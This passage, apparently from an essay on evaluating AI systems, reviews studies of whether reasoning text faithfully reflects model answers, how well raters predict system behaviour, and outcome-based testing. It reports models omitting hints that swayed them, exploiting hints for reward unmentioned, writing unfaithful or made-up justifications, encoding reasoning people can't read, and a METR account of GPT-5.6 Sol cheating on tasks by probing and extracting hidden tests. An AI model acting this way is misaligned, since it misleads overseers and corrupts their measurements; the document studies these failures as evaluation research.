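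The researchers then tested whether four language models, acting as judges, could find these steps by reading the text and rating each step's importance. The best judge scored about one ninth of what a perfect judge could have scored, given the noise in the estimates. Training the judges on examples helped a great deal when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the maximum achievable. When the final answer was right, the figure was 8% to 16%, against a maximum of 72%.

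This difference may arise partly because models often settled on a wrong answer only in the step that states it, and a judge can easily learn to pick that step. Finding the important step in a correct solution is harder. The step about the coordinates mattered because nearly half of the other ways the model might have continued would have ended in a different answer. Clearer writing would help little, because a reader sees only the continuation that happened and would have to know how often this model goes wrong at such a point.

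Du and colleagues used language models, not people, as judges, so their results don't show how well a human expert would do. The models that wrote the reasoning were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks were mathematical. Still, the study's measure avoids the main weakness of the deletion test because it doesn't count changes in wording that leave the final answer the same.

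They acknowledge that it also has a weakness, which is that a necessary step can have no advantage. Suppose a pupil never gets a long division wrong. Her chance of reaching 78 for 468 ÷ 6 is 100% before she writes anything and 100% after every line, so each line has an advantage of zero, although she couldn't do the division without writing the lines down.

The same point applies to one of the paper's broader conclusions. With thinking mode off, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were already likely at the first step to end correctly. Turning it on raised that share to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to respond. But the probability at the first step reflects the reasoning the model has yet to write, so a high value may mean only that the model reliably works the problem out as it writes.

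### Influences the text leaves out

A reader can understand every sentence of a reasoning text and still be misled if the text omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful text should mention the hint.

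Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that a text is complete. In another of the paper's experiments, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning texts mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

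Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. He found 10,276 cases in which a hint given in words had changed the answer. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was almost unrelated to this rate.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's second method accepted any text containing suitable keywords, such as "the professor said", and passed the rest to a panel of three other language models.

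| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
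| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. A likely reason is that many texts mention the professor's view and then argue for the answer as if it didn't depend on that view. A rater who read such a text would know that the model had processed the hint, but not that the hint had determined its answer.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 39% Chen and colleagues had found. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher rate therefore can't be read as progress, and neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

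Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint. But an unsure model may change its answer after any change to the prompt, and if the hint didn't influence the answer, the model has no reason to mention it in its reasoning text. Counting these switches makes models look less faithful than they are.

A rater who sees only the final answer learns less about the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts in Young's experiment mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, though an answer of a few lines leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

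Even when a model's reasoning text mentions a hint, the rest of the reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the answer the cue suggested 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue. In most cases the cue had nearly determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

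### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so a developer might ask whether the same thing happens when nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning on plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that make the same comparison in opposite directions, so one answer must be yes and the other no. They had 15 models, plus one without the usual further training, reason through and answer each question ten times.

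For example, the Ajay River is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each text would look reasonable to someone who read only that one.

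Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to questions of that type also had to lean towards yes or no, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. The rates ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. Earlier versions of the paper reported 3.2% to 19.6%, and the figures fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

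These rates are much lower than those from the hint experiments, but they are shares of all the questions asked, while the hint experiments count only cases in which something had already swayed the model. The criteria are also strict and detect only one kind of bias, a leaning towards yes or no.

The bias may not have come before the reasoning. The wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and a text that reports wrongly recalled facts could still be a true record of how the model reached its answer. A median of 52% of a model's unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so recall errors might explain many of them. Recall errors can't explain the median of 18% in which the model cited the same facts both times and argued differently. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity partly reveals the bias before the reasoning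 starts, which supports their view that the model often writes a justification for an answer it already leans towards.

They found another kind of unfaithful text on problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers $n$ there are positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards, though no such examination appears in the text, and gave the correct answer, $n = 1$. When the researchers showed the step ruling out those values to the same model in a separate conversation, it classified the step as invalid. Someone had to read the text for gaps to notice the missing proof, since a grader checking only the final answer would have given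 full marks.

Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers, and were generally more consistent on the paired questions. More reasoning didn't always help, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to answer for lack of information when it had a budget of 1,024 tokens, but with 64,000 tokens it declined less often and sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no.

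### When the model needs the text

Researchers who defend the use of reasoning text reply that these experiments mostly study cases in which the model could have answered without it. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything, so it need not mention the hint. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a reader has a better chance of seeing them. Du and colleagues cite two 2025 works, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

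*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model would need to write out its reasoning. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations one after another. Some tasks need a chain of operations that grows with the size of the problem and eventually exceeds this limit. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and continue the computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that an idealised transformer that may write $t(n)$ tokens for an input of length $n$ can simulate any $t(n)$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

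Du and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On the difficult AIME competition problems, nearly every response from the models they tested contained at least one consequential step, while on the easier GSM8K many contained none. For the deletion experiment, Levy and colleagues chose GSM8K problems so that participants could follow them, and both models solved every one. Models need their reasoning text least on problems they find this easy, so people might do better on harder problems, provided they could still understand them.

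An evaluator can check whether a model needs its reasoning text for a particular task by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and found that how much the answer depended on the text varied greatly from task to task. If the model gives the same answers with the text cut off after the first line, it did not need the rest, however relevant it looks.

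The theory only partly supports the defence of reasoning text. It shows that a model must write something to solve certain problems, but not that the words mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text in a form that people can't read. The text may also be incomplete, even if the model needs part of it. For example, a model may have to write out two dates to compare them, but a bias towards answering yes, which the text doesn't mention, may affect which dates it writes.

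The reply is strongest when an evaluator is looking for something that takes many steps to work out, such as a complicated plan. It helps little with influences that need no working out, such as flattery, a preference for the first option or a hint about the grader.

### What a clean trace supports

A clear, orderly reasoning text easily convinces readers that they know how the model got its answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four types of reasoning text for questions about the timing of events: DeepSeek-R1's own texts, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of them, GPT-4o-mini's explanations of them, and texts that a simple program assembled from the relevant facts. Each person saw only one type.

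R1's texts got the lowest ratings, averaging about 3.4 out of 5, and the program's texts got the highest on nearly every question. Participants gave the program's texts 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, although those texts didn't record any model's reasoning. Yet when the researchers trained four small models on each type of text, three of the four were most accurate after training on R1's. The ratings measure only how well people felt they understood, and R1's texts are long and repetitive. But the study shows that a reader's feeling of understanding depends little on where the text came from.

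A rater can still learn a good deal from a reasoning text by treating it as an argument rather than as a record of the model's computation. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true, however the model produced it. When she finds an invalid step, as in the Putnam example, she has a reason to distrust the answer that she could not have found by reading the answer alone. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is more useful for discounting bad outputs than for certifying good ones.

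If a text mentions an improper influence, that is good evidence that the model took it in. If the text doesn't mention one, the evidence is weaker, and how much weaker depends on the model. Suppose a certain kind of hint sways 30% of a model's answers. Suppose also that the text acknowledges the hint in 70% of those cases, and never when the hint had no effect. If a text is silent about the hint, the probability that the hint swayed the answer anyway is

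$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 0.11$$

Chen and colleagues found an acknowledgement rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, if the reasoning text doesn't mention an influence, the rater's estimate of the probability that it affected the output falls only from 30% to about 24%. She can make this calculation only for influences she has thought of and whose acknowledgement rate someone has measured.

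A model's sound argument for one answer is also weak evidence that its next answer will be right. The pupils likewise showed correct working for 468 ÷ 6 and then got 624 ÷ 6 wrong.

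## Testing whether raters can predict a given system

People predicted ChatGPT 3.5's mistakes in maths badly and AlexNet's mistakes with images fairly well, so an evaluator can't know in advance whether imagining the reasoning behind outputs will work for the system she has to judge. She can find out by having raters write down what they expect the system to do before she runs it. This test takes little effort, but almost any rater will pass if it is designed carelessly.

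### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tests for comparing explanations of AI systems, and both also work for testing raters. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, sometimes with an explanation, and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, as most later studies use the term, a person sees an input and the system's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed input. In the original version, the person instead says what change would produce a desired output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses that version, asking people to change one attribute of a case to get a different prediction from the AI. It suits someone who wants to know how a rejected applicant could get a loan, but a rater usually has to predict an output.

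Suppose a company uses a model to answer refund requests, and its policy allows refunds within 30 days. In a forward test, the rater reads a customer's letter and predicts whether the model will grant the refund. In a counterfactual test, she reads a letter about a kettle bought 40 days ago, along with the model's refusal, and predicts what the model would do if the customer had bought it 20 days ago. She can answer that by applying the policy. Asking her what the model would do if the customer had threatened to call a lawyer is more revealing. The policy gives no reason for a different answer, so she has to know something about this particular model.

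Both tests concern what the system will answer, "regardless of the true output" (Doshi-Velez and Kim), which is different from whether the answer will be right. A rater can be sure that a calculator will divide 7993 by 27 correctly without knowing the result herself. If she has noticed that a model refuses nearly all medical questions, she can predict that it will probably refuse the next one without knowing whether it should.

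When a rater expects a system to make a mistake, predicting its answer is harder than predicting that it will be wrong, because she has to say which mistake it will make. A teacher who predicts that a pupil will get 624 ÷ 6 wrong may only think that he is weak at division. If she predicts that he will write 14 instead of 104, she has probably worked out that he leaves out zeros. Predictions of right and wrong are enough for someone who only has to decide which outputs to check, but someone who relies on imagined reasoning to foresee how a system will behave should have to predict its answers.

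A rater can also predict a system's right answers just by solving the problems herself, as Stich did with Nichols's sum. Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* so that people couldn't succeed by always guessing the correct label.

### Running the test

An evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the range of inputs that the raters should be able to predict, such as refund requests in English from private customers, and draw test items at random from real ones.
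2. Add changed versions of some of these inputs.
3. Have each rater record a prediction and her confidence in it for every item before she sees any output.
4. Run the system several times on each input.
5. Compare the raters' scores with those of simple baselines chosen beforehand.
6. Repeat the test with new items whenever the developer updates the model.

Raters need to record their predictions before seeing the output, because once they have seen it, they can nearly always think of reasoning that leads to it. The output will then seem predictable even if they would not have predicted it.

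Choosing the changed inputs needs the most care. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise several ways earlier researchers chose them. Changing one thing at a time can't show how a model combines several factors. Inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, produces cases that would never occur, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. And if the new input is too far from the old one, the test measures something else. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a rater has to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

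Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by pairing real cases that differ in at most two features, for example two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol. A company with a large archive of letters could do the same.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* has people judge whether an explanation logically implies an answer to the new question. If it doesn't, the researchers count the question as unsimulatable and leave it out of the score. This approach makes people's judgements more consistent, so it is sensible for grading explanations. An evaluator who is testing raters should keep such questions in, because in ordinary use raters will fill gaps in the explanation with their own common sense, which, as the paper points out, the model may not share.

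The evaluator needs several runs because many systems give different outputs for the same input. If a model grants a certain refund in 60% of runs, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than 60% of the time. In general, if $q_i$ is the probability of the system's most common answer to item $i$, the highest score anyone can expect on $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

A rater who scores 75% when the ceiling is 78% has done very well.

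After an update, the evaluator can run the new model on the old items to see what has changed, but she needs new items to test the raters, because they may remember the old outputs. The update may also make explanations more or less useful for prediction. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations became more useful during the later training of one model, Olmo 3.

### What a score of 82% means

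Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 items right, and a rater has predicted for each item whether it would. If she is correct about 82 of them, she has done only slightly better than someone who predicted "right" every time, who would have been correct about 80.

The rater's score can differ from this baseline only on items where she expected a failure. If she foresaw $h$ of the 20 failures and raised $f$ false alarms, her score is $80 + h - f$. A score of 82 therefore means that $h$ is 2 more than $f$, which can happen in very different ways. Take two raters, Ruth and Carol:

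| | Always "right" | Ruth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items she expected the system to fail | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Failures among these items | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct predictions out of 100 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Share of the 20 failures foreseen | 0% | 10% | 50% |

A paired comparison counts how often a rater was correct on the items where she and the baseline disagreed. Carol disagreed with the baseline 18 times and was correct 10 times. If each disagreement were a coin toss, she would do at least that well about 41% of the time. Ruth disagreed with it twice and was correct both times, which would happen by luck 25% of the time. Neither has shown that she predicts better overall than someone who always says "right".

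Carol looks better when the failures are scored separately. If she had picked 18 items at random, she would have found three or four failures on average, and ten or more only about once in 5,000 tries. So she clearly knows something about where this system fails. If the company has time to check 18 of these replies, it should let her choose them. Ruth correctly flagged only two of the 20 failures.

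Their confidence matters too. Suppose Ruth said she was 95% sure of every prediction. She is badly calibrated, because only 82% of those predictions came true. The Brier score measures the cost of this. If $p_i$ is the stated probability that the system gets item $i$ right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. Someone who gave every item an 80% chance would score 0.160. Ruth scores about 0.165, so her probabilities are slightly less useful than the system's average success rate. If Carol gave a 44% chance of success to the items she was worried about and 88% to the rest, which is how they turned out, she would score 0.132.

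With only twenty failures, Carol's true rate of foreseeing them could still plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. For a related kind of test, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) recommends including extra cases in which the model was wrong. This gives a better estimate of how well raters foresee failures, but the evaluator has to report that estimate separately because the overall score no longer reflects ordinary use.

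When raters predict the system's answers rather than whether it succeeds, the corresponding baseline is to predict the correct answer every time. In a counterfactual test, the evaluator should also compare raters with someone who always predicts the same answer as before. That baseline is hard to beat if most of the changes don't affect the system's answer.

### Explanations and human predictions

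Many systems explain their answers, so an evaluator may want to know whether the explanations help raters predict a system's outputs. Hase and Bansal measured this by testing people twice. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test worked in a similar way, and Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in it to the explanations. Some of that improvement could also come from thinking about the same questions twice. They could have checked this with a group that repeated the test without explanations.

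In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a similar design with a language model. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and made seven changed versions of each. A total of 28 volunteers made 700 predictions of GPT-4's answers to these versions without seeing its explanation of the original answer, then predicted the same answers again with the explanation. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning, and others were justifications GPT-4 wrote after answering.

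The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. They raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth call the accuracy gain modest and warn that a study of this size can't measure small effects well. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because raters who feel much surer but are hardly more accurate will check less.

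Accuracy depended far more on how the researchers had changed the question than on whether people saw an explanation. When the new question replaced a word such as "all" with a weaker or stronger one, people were correct 82% of the time without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, for example by asking whether France's president would visit Berlin if France had a president and no king, they were correct only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so people's ideas about GPT-4 made their predictions worse on these questions.

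The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations help when they are relevant to the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme of free school lunches for eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict that GPT-4 would say few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and Hong and Roth describe volunteers who abandoned a correct prediction after reading one. In their example, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

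### Language models as stand-ins for raters

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most recent studies have language models make the predictions. Hong and Roth also used two models as judges. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges' averages cover explanations from three models and the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The judges could also apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On questions with two possible answers, a judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so an evaluator who wants to know whether people can predict a system has to test people.

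Model judges can still show whether an explanation contains information that would help someone predict. Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made 7,000 pairs of decisions, mostly from tables of real data, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the second decision in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

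$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produced. For instance, a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.30. The gains from the 18 models' explanations ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average doesn't show. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A rater who relied on the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would continue.

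Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For one model, Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues calculated that someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would achieve 78% of the possible improvement, compared with the 36% achieved using its explanations.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the system

An explanation can help someone predict a model's answers without containing much information about that model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were slightly more useful, achieving 35.9% of the possible improvement for the GPT-5 family, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. Results for the other four families were similar. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves.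 They may be right, but explanations from models without that knowledge still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger difference in reading comprehension. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, after seeing their answer to the first. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. A sentence naming the part of the passage that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential single word added almost nothing.

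In their study with volunteers, Hong and Roth had found no such advantage for step-by-step reasoning over later justifications when models made the predictions. The reading task probably explains the difference, because reasoning about a passage can mention facts that also answer other questions about it. In one of the paper's examples, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. Anyone who read that sentence would expect any competent model to give no answer. One model's reasoning still improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average, compared with 24 points for the model that wrote it.

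Poché and colleagues found that model judges can do well without any explanation. They studied small classifiers, for example one that identifies a person's profession from a biography. Half of the test items were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct category would score 50%. But judges that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, a judge must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since

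$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The judges had no information about the classifier, so presumably the same texts misled both.

Adding explanations changed the judges' predictions very little. One method described the classifier's idea of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "D.D.S." and "teeth". The judges averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made them worse.

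Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score highly just by revealing which category each label stands for. An explanation they built to do only that beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. The judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better. The explanations helped more on the hardest task, which was telling apart similar emotions.

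Human raters can take the same shortcut. An evaluator can check for this by including people who have never used the system. If these people predict the system's behavior as well as the experienced raters do, the experienced raters' scores reflect their knowledge of refunds or medicine rather than of the system.

### Predicting strange behaviour

A rater most needs to predict a system when it does something strange. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected such cases, mainly from real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. The researchers measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 responses to each version of the prompt.

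In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain some code. The code included a function that multiplies a random fraction by a parameter named "max", rounds down and adds a parameter named "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function produces numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do lowered the error rate only from 87% to 73%. A rater who imagined a programmer reading too quickly might have predicted the effect of the new names, but probably not that the comment would help so little.

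Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. About half of the claims were true. The false ones were also plausible, since the agent had thought them worth testing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and judged about 74% of the claims about Gemma correctly. None of the three tools it was given for interpreting Gemma's internal activity improved its predictions.

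In a separate experiment with two Qwen models, predictors also did no better with the model's own explanation than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models on explanations that the agents had produced. The new explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong predictors.

This seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues' positive results, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Someone who decides whether a patient has heart disease can list the factors that matter, and a model's list may be roughly right. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is much less likely to give that as the reason. If so, explanations help raters predict routine decisions but may not help when the system behaves oddly. Neither study had people make predictions,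 so this still needs testing with human raters.

### What a good score allows

If a rater beats the baselines, her predictions about similar inputs to the same version of the system deserve some trust. Even if she predicts all 100 test items correctly, she could still be wrong about as many as 3% of such items. If the evaluator tested twenty raters and kept the best one, part of that rater's score is probably luck, so the evaluator should retest her on new items.

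A rater can score well without knowing the system's process. Changing the inputs can expose a mistaken belief about how a pupil divides, but only if someone includes a problem like 624 ÷ 6. A teacher might also have learned to predict the pupil's answers from experience, without imagining his reasoning. Her predictions would be just as useful within the tested range, but they would give no reason to trust her account of how he divides.

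A poor score is ambiguous too. The rater may reason quite unlike the system, or she may have had the wrong information, such as a refund policy that the system never received. The evaluator should rule out wrong information, and check how much the system's answers vary between runs, before concluding that imagining this system's reasoning doesn't work.

Karvonen and colleagues point out about their own test that anyone who can run the model on an input doesn't need to predict the result. Raters' predictions matter for inputs that nobody will run or check, and the test is informative about those inputs only if they resemble the ones tested. If the company starts selling to businesses, or its customers begin using AI to write their letters, the old scores no longer measure how well the raters can predict the replies.

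## Testing outcomes and behaviour without assuming a human process

When raters can't predict what a system will do, an evaluator can still run it on many cases and check the results. She doesn't need any idea of how the system works, as long as she can tell a right result from a wrong one.

### Ways to check a result

The simplest check is an answer key, but the key has to be correct and the system must not have learned the answers in training. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists several reasons why benchmark scores can overestimate what a model can do in practice. One is data contamination, where the training data included the test questions. This seems to happen rather often. Another is approximate retrieval, Subbarao Kambhampati's term for a model piecing together an answer from similar material in its training data. An evaluator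 can avoid contamination by writing new questions after the model's training ends, but if they resemble old ones, the model may still answer them by approximate retrieval.

An evaluator can test computer code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. This shows only that the program is right on those inputs. A division program that always returns 78 will pass if the only test is 468 ÷ 6.

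A machine-checked proof covers every case. The system writes its proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. The evaluator doesn't have to follow the proof, but she does have to read the theorem. Suppose a system proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that theorem, because the theorem doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

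Real-world results come closest to what a company cares about, but they are slow to arrive and usually incomplete. For example, a company that counted complaints would learn about refunds it wrongly refused but not those it wrongly granted, because customers don't complain about receiving money.

### No failures in 300 trials

To say anything about future cases, the evaluator has to sample. Suppose she draws 300 letters at random from a large archive of refund requests, runs the model on them and finds that every decision follows the policy. If the model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a failure rate of 1%, this is

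$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

A model that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore handle all 300 letters without a failure less than 5% of the time, so she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after $n$ trials without a failure, she can conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly $3/n$. To show that the model fails less than once in 10,000 letters, she would need about 30,000 letters without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise her upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

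A random sample can expose faults that nobody has thought of. Take the pupil who leaves out zeros. About one in ten three-digit numbers has a zero in the middle, so 300 random problems with three-digit answers would include about thirty that he gets wrong. His teacher wouldn't need a theory about zeros to find out that he can't be relied on.

The limit applies only to letters drawn the same way as her sample. Suppose that 0.3% of the archive comes from business customers and that the model gets all of those letters wrong. The chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is $0.997^{300}$, or about 41%. If businesses later send a fifth of the company's mail, the model will fail on that fifth, even though the original calculation was correct.

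The trials also have to be independent, so 300 letters based on ten templates may be worth little more than ten.

### Passing by an unintended route

A system can also pass a check in a way its designer never intended. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, so estimates for the strongest models depend on a few tasks.

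In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

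| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on METR detecting the cheating, since an undetected exploit still counts as a success. METR adds that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

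METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. The scores are weaker support than an independent measurement would have been, because they came from the developer and a model can cheat on other benchmarks too.

Outcome checks don't entirely avoid the problem of imagined reasoning. A designer who writes hidden tests for code imagines how a programmer would try to pass them, and may leave open a route that few programmers would look for. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping the tests and answers on a computer the system can't reach, and by having someone review what the system did in a sample of its successes.

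### Removing a suspected cue

Psychologists who study animals have long seen their subjects pass tests in unexpected ways. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin known as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher, had spent years teaching him and believed the horse could calculate. In 1904 a commission examined Hans and found no trick.

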